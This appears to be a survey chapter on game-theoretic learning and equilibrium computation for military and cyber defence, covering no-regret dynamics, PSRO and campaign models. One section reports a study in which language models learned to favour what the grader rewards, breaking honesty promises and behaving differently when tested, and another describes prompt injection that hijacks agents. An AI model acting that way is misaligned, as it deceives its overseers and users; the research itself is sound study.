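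Suppose two no-regret learners play a zero-sum game against each other. The attacker gains g per round on average, with average regret ε₁, and the defender has average regret ε₂. No fixed strike would have earned the attacker more than g + ε₁ per round on average, so the defender's average mix loses at most that much against any attacker. Similarly, the attacker's average mix earns at least g − ε₂ against any defender. The value of the game lies between these two amounts, so the defender's average mix has exploitability of at most ε₁ + ε₂. For two Hedge players over 10,000 nights, this bound is about 0.035.

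In general-sum games, the same rules approach only a coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator again recommends an action to each player, but each must decide whether to obey before hearing the recommendation. The condition is that no player i would do better by committing to some fixed action b:

E[u_i(a)] ≥ E[u_i(b, a_−i)].

This allows some very odd behaviour. Suppose two vehicles pass in a narrow channel every day. Each earns 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and nothing otherwise, and going slowly costs 0.1 whatever the other vehicle does. Both go slowly every day, keeping left on even days and right on odd days, and earn 0.9. A vehicle that had gone fast and kept left every day would have averaged only 0.5. So neither vehicle has any regret, although going slowly is a mistake every single day. (Hedge would soon drop the slow option. The no-regret property by itself doesn't rule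 it out.)

### Good on average, bad on the night

The zero-sum guarantee applies to the average of the agent's play over training, and its policy at any given moment can still be very bad. Matching pennies, the two-site contest with equal sites, shows how. The guard wins a penny if the attacker strikes the site it is guarding and loses one otherwise. In equilibrium both sides choose each site half the time, and the value of the game is zero.

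Suppose each player sees the other's current probabilities and updates by Hedge with η = 1/2. The guard starts at site A with probability 0.6, and the attacker strikes A with probability 0.5. The attacker's expected payoff is 0.4 a night lower from striking A than from striking B, so it multiplies its odds of striking A by e^(−0.2), which lowers the probability to 0.45. The guard then shifts towards B, the attacker responds by shifting towards A, and the pattern continues.

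| Nights played | Guard's probability of standing at A | Guard's average so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.497 |
| 14 | 0.84 | 0.496 |
| 23 | 0.04 | 0.495 |

After 23 nights the guard's average is almost perfect, and an attacker who always struck A would win 0.92 of a penny a night against the guard's current policy. The attacker's average is still 0.42 and needs more nights to settle.

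The spiral arises because the players adjust in steps of finite size. Let p be the guard's probability of choosing A and q the attacker's. If the players adjusted continuously, p(1 − p)q(1 − q) would stay constant and their probabilities would move around a closed loop forever. A finite step follows the tangent to the loop, so it lands slightly outside. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. The averages still converge because a player's log-odds are a running total of its opponent's imbalances, and this total grows much more slowly than the number of nights, so the average imbalance shrinks to zero.

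Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved in 2018 that a large family of no-regret rules cycles in this way in zero-sum games whose equilibrium mixes all the actions. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer had already found that learning can be chaotic in versions of rock-paper-scissors. Some theorists have responded by studying the long-run behaviour of learning instead of the equilibria. *Swim till You Sink* (2024) makes computing that behaviour its goal.

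This matters to a military user because a deployed agent is normally a snapshot of the network when training stopped. A snapshot from night 23 would guard site A one night in 25. Its training record might not look alarming, since its opponent was cycling through strategies too and each side won about as much as the other. Averaging the numbers inside the saved networks doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't average their behaviour. The designer has to keep many earlier versions and draw one at random for each contest, train a separate network to imitate the average behaviour, or use an algorithm whose latest policy is designed to converge.

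### Players who see only their own payoffs

Outside zero-sum games, one obstacle to reaching equilibrium is that a player rarely knows the others' payoffs. In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied "uncoupled" rules, under which a player adjusts to its own payoffs and to what everyone is doing, but not to the others' payoffs. Hedge and most reinforcement learning methods are uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth uncoupled rule without memory or randomness leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game that has only one Nash equilibrium.

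Three players are enough for the proof. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Each has two actions, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to mix evenly. When player 2 mixes evenly, player 1 is indifferent. Whether the players are then at an equilibrium depends on the other two players' payoffs, which player 1 can't see, and for some payoffs they would be. A rule that always settles at equilibria must therefore keep player 1 still whenever player 2 mixes evenly, whatever player 1 happens to be doing. The same goes for the others. Near the equilibrium, then, each player's movement depends only on the imbalance of the player it is watching:

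dx₁/dt = c₁x₂, dx₂/dt = c₂x₃, dx₃/dt = c₃x₁,

where x_i is player i's distance from an even mix and the constants come from the rule. Solutions grow or shrink as e^(λt), with λ³ = c₁c₂c₃. Every nonzero number has a cube root with a positive real part, so some small error always grows and carries the players away. (The theorem sets aside the borderline case in which one of the constants is zero.)

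Players can find an equilibrium by searching at random, keeping their current strategy when they are satisfied and trying another when they aren't, but the search can be very long. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) considers two players with N actions each, who know only their own payoffs. It proves, without relying on any unproved assumption, that they must exchange about N^(2 − o(1)) bits to find even an approximate equilibrium with a fixed small error. That is nearly as many bits as it would take to send a whole payoff table, although describing the equilibrium takes only about log² N bits. Players who communicate only through their actions reveal at most log N bits each per round, so they need nearly as many rounds as the table has entries.

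*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some games every possible dynamic, even one designed with full knowledge of the payoffs, has long-run behaviour that is not a Nash equilibrium. The proof is topological. In some games the equilibria form a closed ring, while the space of all mixed strategies is a solid with no hole in it. Roughly, a continuous motion that carried every starting point to the ring, and stayed there despite tiny disturbances, would have to shrink the solid onto the ring without tearing it, which is impossible. Such rings need finely balanced payoffs, but the paper extends the result to approximate equilibria, and the games covered by that extension are not vanishingly rare.

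### How hard the calculation is

A designer might compute an equilibrium directly instead of relying on learning. Linear programming does this quickly for two-player zero-sum games, and it can also find a coarse correlated equilibrium in any game small enough to write out as a table. Nash equilibria of general-sum games are much harder to compute. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) placed the problem in a class called PPAD.

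The model problem in this class is called End of the Line. It involves a set of points, far too many to list, joined by arrows so that each point has at most one arrow in and one out. A short program gives the neighbours of any point. One point has an arrow out and none in, so a line starts there, and the task is to find an end. An end must exist, just as Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, but following the arrows to it could take longer than the age of the universe. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class, including End of the Line. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

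The apparent difficulty of computing equilibria also limits learning. If agents following an easily computed rule always reached equilibrium in a reasonable number of rounds, a programmer could find an equilibrium efficiently by simulating them. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) makes a stronger conjecture, that every problem in PPAD could be solved efficiently if every game had a convergent dynamic whose individual steps were easy to compute, no matter how many steps it needed.

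Allowing a small error does not always make an equilibrium easier to compute. According to *Pure-Circuit* (2022), Daskalakis and colleagues' hardness result covered only exponentially small errors, and Chen, Deng and Teng extended it to errors that shrink polynomially as the game grows. With many players, the problem stays PPAD-hard even for some fixed error. With two players and a fixed error, a faster method takes about n^(log n) steps for n actions. It works because a few random draws from an equilibrium strategy approximate it closely, so a computer can try every small collection of actions.

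Part of the evidence that no algorithm could do much better than n^(log n) relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is false. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of short logical conditions. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0. In October 2026 an OpenAI model found a faster algorithm. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time as 2 to the power O(n log log n/√(log n)), apart from a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a refutation that an internal Claude model found independently.

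The bounds that relied directly on the hypothesis were mostly about finding a *good* approximate equilibrium, such as one that gives the players a high total payoff. They can no longer be cited as they were, but the reductions behind them are still valid. These reductions turn a 3-SAT problem with n variables into a game with roughly 2^√n actions, so a polynomial-time method for such games would solve 3-SAT in about 2^√n steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The new algorithm is much slower than that. Finding an *exact* equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, a result that does not depend on the hypothesis.

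For finding *any* approximate equilibrium of a two-player game, Rubinstein (2017), in *Settling the Complexity of Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, relied on a different assumption, sometimes called "ETH for PPAD". It holds that End of the Line itself takes about 2^n steps, where n is the size of the program describing the line. The new algorithm does not refute this assumption. End of the Line can be rewritten as a 3-SAT problem of about the same size, so the algorithm does speed it up, but by less than the logarithmic factors the assumption allows in the exponent. Rubinstein's bound of nearly n^(log n) therefore still stands, but it depends on an assumption that *Sum-of-Squares meets Nash* had already described as strong and new, and that now looks somewhat less natural.

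None of this changes what a defence analyst can compute. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out from the algorithm's settings that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that will ever fit in a computer.

### Half of the wrong equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. If training gives each side's agent an equilibrium strategy, the two strategies form an equilibrium together, even if they come from different equilibria. The attacker's strategy guarantees at least the game's value v and the defender's concedes at most v, so together they produce exactly v and neither side can gain by changing strategy.

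In a general-sum game, strategies from different equilibria aren't always interchangeable. With a fine of 1.5 for going forward, the drone game has two pure equilibria. In each, one state goes forward and gets 3.5 while the other holds back and gets 0. Suppose each state trains its agent in a private simulator against a copy of the rival, and each state's training happens to settle on the equilibrium in which its own drones go forward. Both have found an equilibrium of the correct game, and both expect 3.5. When the agents meet, both go forward and each gets −0.5, the worst result in the table.

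Allies can have the same problem without any conflict of interest. Two drones might succeed only if one scouts while the other relays its signals. One laboratory may train its pair together and end up with the convention "the drone that launches first scouts", while an allied laboratory ends up with "the drone that launches second scouts". Each pair coordinates perfectly, but if one drone from each pair flies together, both scout or both relay. More training in self-play won't reveal the fault, because each agent keeps meeting partners that share its convention. The laboratories can find it by testing agents from separate training runs together, or avoid it by agreeing on the convention beforehand.

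An agent's initial policy can also determine which equilibrium it reaches. In the stag hunt between the two states, holding back yields 12q − 10 more than going forward, where q is the probability that the rival holds back. If both agents start as untrained networks that pick each action about half the time, q is about 1/2, and holding back yields about 4 less than going forward. Both agents therefore learn to go forward, even if neither has hostile aims, and each ends up with 1. Mutual restraint is also an equilibrium and would have given each of them 5.

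### What the agent learned to want

The analysis so far assumes that the agent pursues the payoffs assigned to it. Training doesn't ensure this, because it selects behaviour that scores well, and different aims can produce the same score.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for one such aim, that of doing whatever the model believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. As long as it rewards what the developers intend, a model with this aim behaves the same as one that has learned to do what they intend, so observation alone can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same model further on synthetic documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a company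 leadership that values honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. They then compared the two copies on the same tasks. They avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise that as a test.

The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model could complete the work only by breaking a promise to a supervisor to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also became more likely, on average, to side with the grader over users or developers as training progressed. Their preferences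 between the other parties changed comparatively little. A separate model trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

This is good evidence that a learned aim can differ from the assigned reward, and that more training can increase the difference. But it comes mainly from one training run, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The late version's rate of 87 per cent was also close to its rate before it saw any documents, so most of the effect came from documents that made it more honest. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because anticipating the grader is a single strategy that earns reward in many training environments.

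A small error about what an agent wants can undo a cooperative equilibrium. In the original drone game, without fines, patient states could cooperate if δ, the weight on the next round, was at least 1/2. Suppose one state's agent has learned to value each sortie for its own sake, by an amount b that appears in nobody's table. Its temptation payoff becomes 5 + b and its punishment payoff 1 + b, and the threshold rises to

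δ ≥ (2 + b)/4.

If b = 1.5, the agent cooperates only if δ is at least 0.875. While δ is 0.9, it cooperates as its designers expect, so they learn nothing from years of good behaviour. If tension makes the future less certain and δ falls to 0.8, it defects, even though cooperation should be safe under the official payoffs. If b is 2 or more, no amount of patience is enough to make it cooperate.

Estimating an agent's payoffs by watching it play can fail completely in a contest with a mixed equilibrium. The guard's equilibrium odds at the two sites depend only on the attacker's payoffs, so an observer who recorded the guard's choices over a thousand nights would learn about the attacker's payoffs but nothing about the guard's.

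Minimax guarantees are more robust, because an agent's exploitability depends on what it does, not why. But exploitability measured in a test must also apply in the field. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given setting, so an agent that behaves well when it believes it is being tested may have a different payoff table when it doesn't.

### Players who weigh the odds differently

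Some players don't maximise an expected payoff of any kind. The best-known model of how people depart from it is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more sharply than gains of the same size, and give too much weight to small probabilities. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, use the standard formulas, in which a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a probability p of a gain has weight

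w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

A 1 per cent chance then counts as about 5.5 per cent.

In the contest over sites worth 3 and 1, with the guard at A three nights in four, such an attacker values a strike on A (one chance in four of gaining 3) at 0.76 and a strike on B (three chances in four of gaining 1) at 0.57. It is no longer indifferent and always strikes A. The defender still loses 0.75 a night, as the minimax theorem guarantees, but it could now do better by guarding A more often, because this attacker prefers A until the guard is there with probability 0.83. Just below that probability, the defender loses about 0.51 a night. If the attacker is actually an ordinary expected-payoff maximiser, however, it will switch to B and the defender will lose 0.83 a night.

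Nash's existence theorem can also fail under prospect theory. An ordinary player who is indifferent between two actions is equally happy with any lottery over them. A player who distorts probabilities may prefer both actions to every lottery and so refuse to randomise, in which case a contest whose only equilibrium is mixed no longer has one. Waldner and colleagues instead use the equilibrium in beliefs, in which each player picks a single action and the probabilities describe what its opponents believe about that choice. Those beliefs give weight only to actions that would be best responses. Such an equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions. With a suitable reference point, the pure equilibria are the same as the ordinary ones, but the mixed equilibria can be quite different. This can affect contests between a guard and an attacker, which normally have only mixed equilibria.

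Waldner and colleagues then simulated games with two actions per player between learning agents that maximise expected payoff and agents that follow prospect theory. In some games the two kinds of agent were barely distinguishable, and in others the known quirks of prospect theory appeared. The simulations used formulas to represent people, so the results show what follows if people behave as the theory describes.

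A milder model keeps the payoffs but assumes that players make mistakes. In a quantal response, a player chooses better actions more often, but not always, with probabilities given by the log-linear formula. If the attacker of the two sites responds this way at a temperature of 0.5, the defender's best reply is to guard A with a probability of about 0.82 instead of 0.75. This reduces the defender's average loss only from 0.75 to 0.72. If the attacker makes fewer mistakes than the model assumes and always strikes B, the loss rises to 0.82, so the defender risks an extra loss of 0.07 to save 0.03.

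## Simulation: computing equilibria of games too large to write down

The games in the earlier sections fit into a small table or a formula, but a contest between an intruder and the defenders of a company's network is too large for either. Each side has an enormous number of possible policies, and researchers can find the payoffs for a pair of policies only by simulating the network. They have two main ways to look for equilibria in games of this size. One works through the game decision by decision and needs a program that encodes the rules. The other treats each whole policy as a single move and needs only a simulator that can play two policies against each other.

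### Regret at every decision

Researchers developed the first method, counterfactual regret minimisation, for poker. A poker player can't see the opponent's cards, so it must act the same way in every situation that looks the same to it. Game theorists call such a group of situations an information set. A player with only 20 information sets and two actions at each has 2^20 complete plans, or more than a million. Running Hedge over all the plans soon becomes impossible as the number of information sets grows.

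Martin Zinkevich and co-workers showed in 2007 that the player can keep a separate account at each information set instead. In each round of practice, the program works out how much better each action would have done there than the player's current mix. It multiplies the difference by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game to that point if the player were trying to get there. (This "if" is the counterfactual.) The running total for action a at information set I is

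R(I, a) = Σ_t π_t(I) [v_t(I, a) − v_t(I)],

where π_t(I) is that probability in round t, v_t(I, a) is the value of taking action a, and v_t(I) is the value of the current mix. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to the totals. If they stand at 6 for raising, 2 for calling and −5 for folding, it raises three times in four and calls otherwise.

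Adding up the largest positive total from each information set gives an upper bound on the player's overall regret. If these totals grow more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret shrinks to zero, and in a two-player zero-sum game the average strategies approach an equilibrium. The player with a million plans needs to keep only 40 running totals.

In 2015, Michael Bowling and co-workers used a version of this method to nearly solve two-player limit Texas hold'em. Their strategy's exploitability was so low that a lifetime of play would not be enough to distinguish it from perfect play. Programs that combined the method with search then beat professionals at no-limit poker. Other games needed neural networks trained largely by self-play. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of human players in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, and its DeepNash played the board wargame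 Stratego at the level of human experts in 2022. In 2025, Samuel Sokota and co-workers built a Stratego program that played well above the level of the best humans and cost a few thousand dollars to train.

### Growing a pool of policies

A detailed military simulator may have far too many situations for a program to keep an account at each one. The second method, policy-space response oracles or PSRO, keeps only a small pool of policies for each side and adds to it as needed. It comes from an earlier method called double oracle, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published in 2003. An "oracle" here is any routine that returns a best response. Double oracle requires an exact one. Marc Lanctot and co-workers replaced it in 2017 with reinforcement learning, which can be used when nobody knows how to calculate a best response. The method starts with one or a few policies on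 each side and repeats four steps:

1. Play every policy in one pool against every policy in the other, several times each, and enter the average payoffs in a matrix.
2. Find an equilibrium of this small matrix game. It gives each side a mixed strategy over the policies in its pool.
3. Train a new policy for each side to do as well as possible against the other side's mixed strategy.
4. Add the new policies to the pools and return to the first step. If neither new policy does better than the mixed strategy its side already has, stop.

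Rock-paper-scissors shows how this works. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and both pools start with "always rock".

| Round | Each side's pool | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing gains | 0 |

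In the second round, paper beats rock and draws with itself, so both sides play only paper. Always playing paper is as exploitable as always playing rock, so a round of PSRO can take a lot of training and bring no visible improvement. The third round reaches the equilibrium because the pools still contain rock and paper. An agent that trained only against its own latest version would answer scissors with rock and repeat the cycle.

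Rock-paper-scissors is a bad case for the method because the pools have to include every possible strategy, whereas in many other games they don't. In the contest over three sites worth 3, 1 and 1/2, the loop can start with the guard and the attacker both at the first site, A. The attacker's best response is to strike the second site, B, and the guard then adds guarding B to its pool. The small game now has the familiar equilibrium, in which the attacker gains 3/4. A strike on the third site would gain at most 1/2, so the loop stops after filling in four of the nine payoffs in the full table.

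If every best response is exact and the number of strategies is finite, the loop always ends at an equilibrium of the full game. No strategy outside the pools can do better, because the oracle would have found it. With trained best responses, this guarantee holds only if training finds an improvement whenever one exists.

### Paying for the payoffs

Cyber defence suits this approach well because both sides adapt, the payoffs come from a simulator, and the actions are already commands on a computer. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, examined where the computing time goes. Solving the matrix takes milliseconds, and training a best response takes one training run of limited length. But each entry in the matrix is an average over many runs of the full simulator, and every policy has to be tested against every policy on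 the other side. With 14 policies a side, the matrix has 196 entries, and four simulator runs per entry makes 784 runs. Doubling the policies to 28 a side quadruples the number of runs to 3,136.

Engineers usually speed up a simulator by leaving out details of the machines and their traffic, which may be what the analyst wanted to study. Lanier and colleagues keep the detailed simulator, run it for a small share of the entries, and use a model to predict the rest. Some predictions will be badly wrong, so the method depends on knowing which errors can do harm.

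Karl Tuyls and co-workers proved the standard result, which depends only on the largest error in the estimated payoffs. If no payoff in the matrix is off by more than τ, an equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2τ-equilibrium of the true one, meaning that no player can gain more than 2τ by changing only its own strategy. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1 and τ = 0.05. If a defender's equilibrium strategy and an alternative both appear to earn 0.60, the first may really earn only 0.55 and the second 0.65, so switching could gain the defender up to 0.10.

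This bound is useless if one entry is wildly wrong, even if that entry concerns an attack that the attacker would never use. Lanier and colleagues therefore weight each error by how often the opponent's equilibrium strategy makes it matter. Let e_ij be the error in the defender's payoff when its policy i meets the attacker's policy j, and let q_j be the probability with which the attacker plays j in the estimated equilibrium. The most the defender could gain by switching is then

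2 × max over i of Σ_j q_j |e_ij|,

and the same goes for the attacker with the roles reversed. Suppose the attacker has three policies, which it plays with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the errors in the defender's payoffs against them are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5. The old bound is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole range of payoffs. The new one is 2 × (0.009 + 0.005) = 0.028.

A still tighter version uses the signs of the errors, because only underestimating an alternative strategy or overestimating the current one can hide a profitable switch.

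It follows that the analyst needs accurate payoffs for every defender policy against the attacker policies in the equilibrium, and for every attacker policy against the defender policies in the equilibrium. If the pools contain n_D and n_A policies, and the equilibrium uses s_D and s_A of them, the number of entries is

n_D s_A + n_A s_D − s_D s_A.

If each side has 21 policies and the equilibrium uses two from each side, this comes to 80 of the 441 entries. If it uses twelve from each side, the number rises to 360, and the analyst might as well simulate all 441. The saving depends on how many policies the equilibrium uses, which the analyst doesn't know in advance but can estimate from the partly filled matrix.

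### Choosing what to simulate

Lanier and colleagues call their method regret-weighted payoff sampling. It describes each policy by a short list of numbers, such as its typical actions in a fixed set of test situations. Several small neural networks learn to predict payoffs from these descriptions, using every payoff measured so far, and the spread of their predictions shows how uncertain they are. The program then solves many randomly varied versions of the estimated game to see how often each policy appears in an equilibrium. It gives each unmeasured entry a score:

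(how much the defender uses policy i) × (how much the attacker uses policy j) × (uncertainty about the payoff).

It usually simulates the entry with the highest score, but 15 per cent of the time it picks one at random. The random picks guard against a policy that looks like a known weak one in every test situation but is dangerous elsewhere. Lanier and colleagues proved that any fixed rule that uses only the descriptions and past results can miss such a policy unless it simulates every entry.

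They first tested the method on artificial games with known payoffs. In one, each policy has a hidden quality, and the payoffs depend on the product of the two sides' qualities. Another is a version of Colonel Blotto in which each side has 21 ways to divide five soldiers among three fields and the two sides value the fields differently. For each method, they ran PSRO sixteen times, with twelve rounds per run and a budget of 5 per cent of the matrix per round. Exploitability here means the most that either side could gain by changing only its own strategy, as a share of the payoff range.

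| How the payoffs were chosen | Exploitability, hidden-quality game | Exploitability, Colonel Blotto | Simulator runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-weighted sampling | 0.024 | 0.082 | 256 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 0.091 | 0.222 | 256 |
| At random | 0.113 | 0.293 | 256 |
| All of them | 0.036 | 0.045 | 784 |

Minimum-regret-first search, an older method, concentrates on whichever pair of policies currently looks closest to an equilibrium. The new method performed worse than this at first, because it had no measurements to learn from in the first round, but performed better as measurements accumulated. Prediction accounted for 62 per cent of the new method's advantage over random choice, and the scoring rule for the rest.

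In the hidden-quality game, the new method did about as well as simulating everything, with a third of the runs. In a separate test, simulating just the 80 entries that matter gave an exploitability of 0.017, compared with 0.033 for simulating all 441. Fewer measurements gave a better answer because each was a noisy average of four runs, and the model smoothed out the noise. However, this game favors the method, because its payoffs follow a pattern that the model can represent exactly and the descriptions of the policies contained the hidden qualities. When Lanier and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random numbers, the older search did slightly better (0.053 against 0.060). In Colonel Blotto, whose payoffs are harder to predict, simulating everything was clearly best.

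They then turned to cyber defence in CyGym, where an attacker takes over machines one at a time and a defender responds without seeing the whole network. They also built a new game in which the machines are language-model agents. The attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read (prompt injection). The agent may then pursue the attacker's goal while still completing its proper task, and it can pass the instructions on to other agents. The defender can audit an agent, give it a fresh prompt, reset it or cut it off. The attacker can't observe resets, so it has to probe agents to find out which ones it still controls.

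In both games, the new method reached the lowest exploitability on the smallest budgets. In the language-model game, it had to measure one new payoff to do this, compared with four when it chose payoffs at random. It had no advantage on a third simulator, Cyberwheel, because the differences between policies were smaller than the noise.

These tests were small. The pools held six or seven policies a side, and all but 11 or 13 entries of the matrix were already known. Lanier and colleagues also measured exploitability within those pools, since nobody can calculate the true equilibrium of either game. The results therefore show that the method can recover the equilibrium of a given pool with little computation, but not how the resulting defence would do against an attacker outside that pool.

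The games are also general-sum, so low exploitability limits how much the attacker can gain by switching strategies, but not how much the defender can lose if it does. In the earlier example with a hospital at site B, the attacker could strike the hospital every time without reducing its own payoff, and this would double the defender's equilibrium loss.

### What an analyst can certify

The tight bounds that Lanier and colleagues propose can be calculated only in test games where the true payoffs are known, because the errors in the formula are differences from those payoffs. They explain this limit in their analysis, but they write in their conclusion that the new bounds don't require the true payoffs.

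They do give a second bound that an analyst could calculate in practice. It assumes that every unmeasured alternative earns the maximum payoff, and it allows for noise in the measured ones. In the tests, this bound always held but was very loose. In the hidden-quality game, it was about 0.94, while the true exploitability was between 0.02 and 0.04.

Most of the remaining slack comes from having only four runs per entry. Halving the allowance for noise takes four times as many runs. If the analyst simulates all 80 entries that matter, a guarantee of 0.25 takes 1,280 runs, fewer than the 1,764 needed to simulate every entry in the matrix four times. A guarantee of 0.10 takes 8,080 runs, and one of 0.05 takes 32,640. An analyst can therefore find a good equilibrium with far fewer runs than it takes to prove that it is good.

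### A campaign with commanders and supply lines

Some military planners' games are small enough to solve outright because their designers have simplified them. *Dynamic Operational Planning in Warfare* (McCarthy, Dahan and White, 2024) extends Haywood's analysis of single battles to a whole campaign. The two sides fight over objectives such as ports, mountain passes and control of the air, arranged in order along several routes. At each stage, each commander can attack or reinforce one objective. Supplies have to follow the route, so a commander can't skip an objective the enemy holds.

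If the defender hasn't reinforced an objective, an attack succeeds with some probability α. A reinforcement independently stops the attack with probability ρ, which lowers the chance of success to α(1 − ρ). These numbers depend on what else each side holds. In the case study, a coalition attacking some high ground starts with a 20 per cent chance. Holding a nearby pass, the waters to the north and other positions reduces its chance of failure by 20, 10, 15 and 5 per cent in turn, so it succeeds with probability

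1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.535.

The game is zero-sum. At each stage, the coalition loses the value of every objective that the adversary holds, and future losses count for a tenth less with each stage. McCarthy and colleagues solve the game with a method that Shapley published in 1953. The program starts with a guess at how much the coalition will lose from each state of the campaign onwards. For each state, it solves a matrix game whose entries are the immediate loss plus the discounted expected loss from the next state. It then replaces the guess with the value of that game, and repeats the process until the values settle. The two-night contest over two sites needed the same calculation, but it could start from the last night instead of a guess.

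With 22 objectives, the case study has 2^22 possible states, or about 4.2 million, but only 51,200 of them can arise under the supply rule. McCarthy and colleagues also proved that each commander should attack or reinforce only at the front, and removed actions that are never better than some other action. These steps, together with a check for equilibria that need no randomising, cut the running time by 72 per cent compared with the standard algorithm.

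A commander could easily miss some of the effects in these results. If the adversary holds ten objectives at the start instead of seven, the coalition's immediate loss is only 0.8 higher, but its expected loss over the whole campaign rises from 11.48 to 21.92. Training the defending country's infantry and supplying a squadron of aircraft makes the southern mountain pass harder to take. The adversary's ground commander then attacks the northern end of the canal 98 per cent of the time, whereas without this investment the commander attacks the pass 91 per cent of the time.

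McCarthy and colleagues conclude that the investment is worth more before the adversary has taken too many objectives, because it reduces the expected loss by 15 per cent from the better starting position and by 9 per cent from the worse one. However, the absolute reduction is larger from the worse position, at 1.93 compared with 1.73. The advice on timing therefore depends on whether the coalition cares about the percentage reduction or the absolute one.

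Because the game is zero-sum and the program solves it almost exactly, the coalition's strategy has a minimax guarantee against every adversary plan the model allows. But the battle odds are expert judgements, and the model assumes that both sides always know who holds what and that holding more territory never spreads a force too thin.

### Four ships and a threshold

A confrontation at sea may involve several parties, each unsure of the others' strength. *Computing Nash Equilibria in Multiplayer DAG-Structured Stochastic Games with Persistent Imperfect Information* (Ganzfried, 2020) models one in the South China Sea. A blue ship tries to pass, and three red ships (a warship, a security ship and an auxiliary vessel) try to stop it. In each round, all four choose an action at the same time, and each action adds to a running total of hostility. Blue or red may then win, or the confrontation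 may continue. A win is worth 100 and a loss −100. If hostility reaches a threshold, fighting breaks out and every ship gets −200.

Each ship is either weak or strong, and only its own crew knows which. If blue has a 50 per cent chance of success against an equal opponent, it has a 25 per cent chance against one twice as strong. The others can learn about a ship's strength from its behaviour, which makes the game much harder to solve. Because hostility can only rise, Ganzfried's algorithm solves the game at each hostility level in order, starting from zero. It uses the strategies it finds at each level to update what the ships believe about each other at the next.

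In the computed strategies, no ship could gain more than about 0.9 by changing its own strategy, roughly 1 per cent of the payoff for a win. That figure is an estimate, because finding a ship's best response to three opponents of unknown strength is also hard. Ganzfried had to halve the threshold, from 300 to 150, to get the check to finish. For a weak security ship, the estimated best payoff was slightly below what the ship was already earning, so the estimate can't be exact.

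The expected payoffs are about −93 for blue and 10 for each red ship. Blue's payoff and a red ship's payoff sum to zero unless there is fighting, so fighting must break out about one time in five. It breaks out this often when every ship plays almost its best, although every ship would rather be defeated than fight. The lower threshold probably makes fighting more likely. With four players, a ship that follows its equilibrium strategy isn't guaranteed any particular payoff if the others follow a different equilibrium.

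### Outside the pool and outside the simulator

PSRO's guarantee holds only if the training step finds a better response whenever one exists. In the contest over sites worth 3 and 1, a defender who overlooks a third site worth 2 can lose 2 every night. PSRO produces the same defence if training never finds a way to strike that site, and it then reports an expected loss of 3/4 and no exploitability. The best defence covers the first site three nights in five and the third on the other two, which limits the expected loss to 1.2 a night.

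Training often fails in this way when the simulation is complex. In *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, a dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Black (2024) trained agents for a combat simulator used in wargames. Agents did better when they observed their surroundings in more detail than distant parts of the map, and when learned policies made the high-level decisions while scripts handled the details. But a full hierarchy of learned commanders and subordinates, the structure most like a real force's, brought no improvement in initial tests. If a training method can't find strong play in a simulator, its failure to find a winning attack is weak evidence that none exists. As a further check, an analyst can train new attackers against a finished defence. Researchers who did this to strong game-playing agents have found serious weaknesses.

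Many cyber-defence simulators don't allow both sides to adapt. Lanier and colleagues list nine in current use, of which five let both the attacker and the defender learn. In one of the others, Yawning Titan, the attacker follows a script with some random choices. A defender trained against it learns a best response to that script and may be easy for other attackers to beat. CybORG, one of the five, underlies the CAGE challenges, a series of public network-defence competitions set up by The Technical Cooperation Program, through which the defence laboratories of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States work together. Early challenges still scored defenders against scripted attackers, so their scores didn't measure exploitability.

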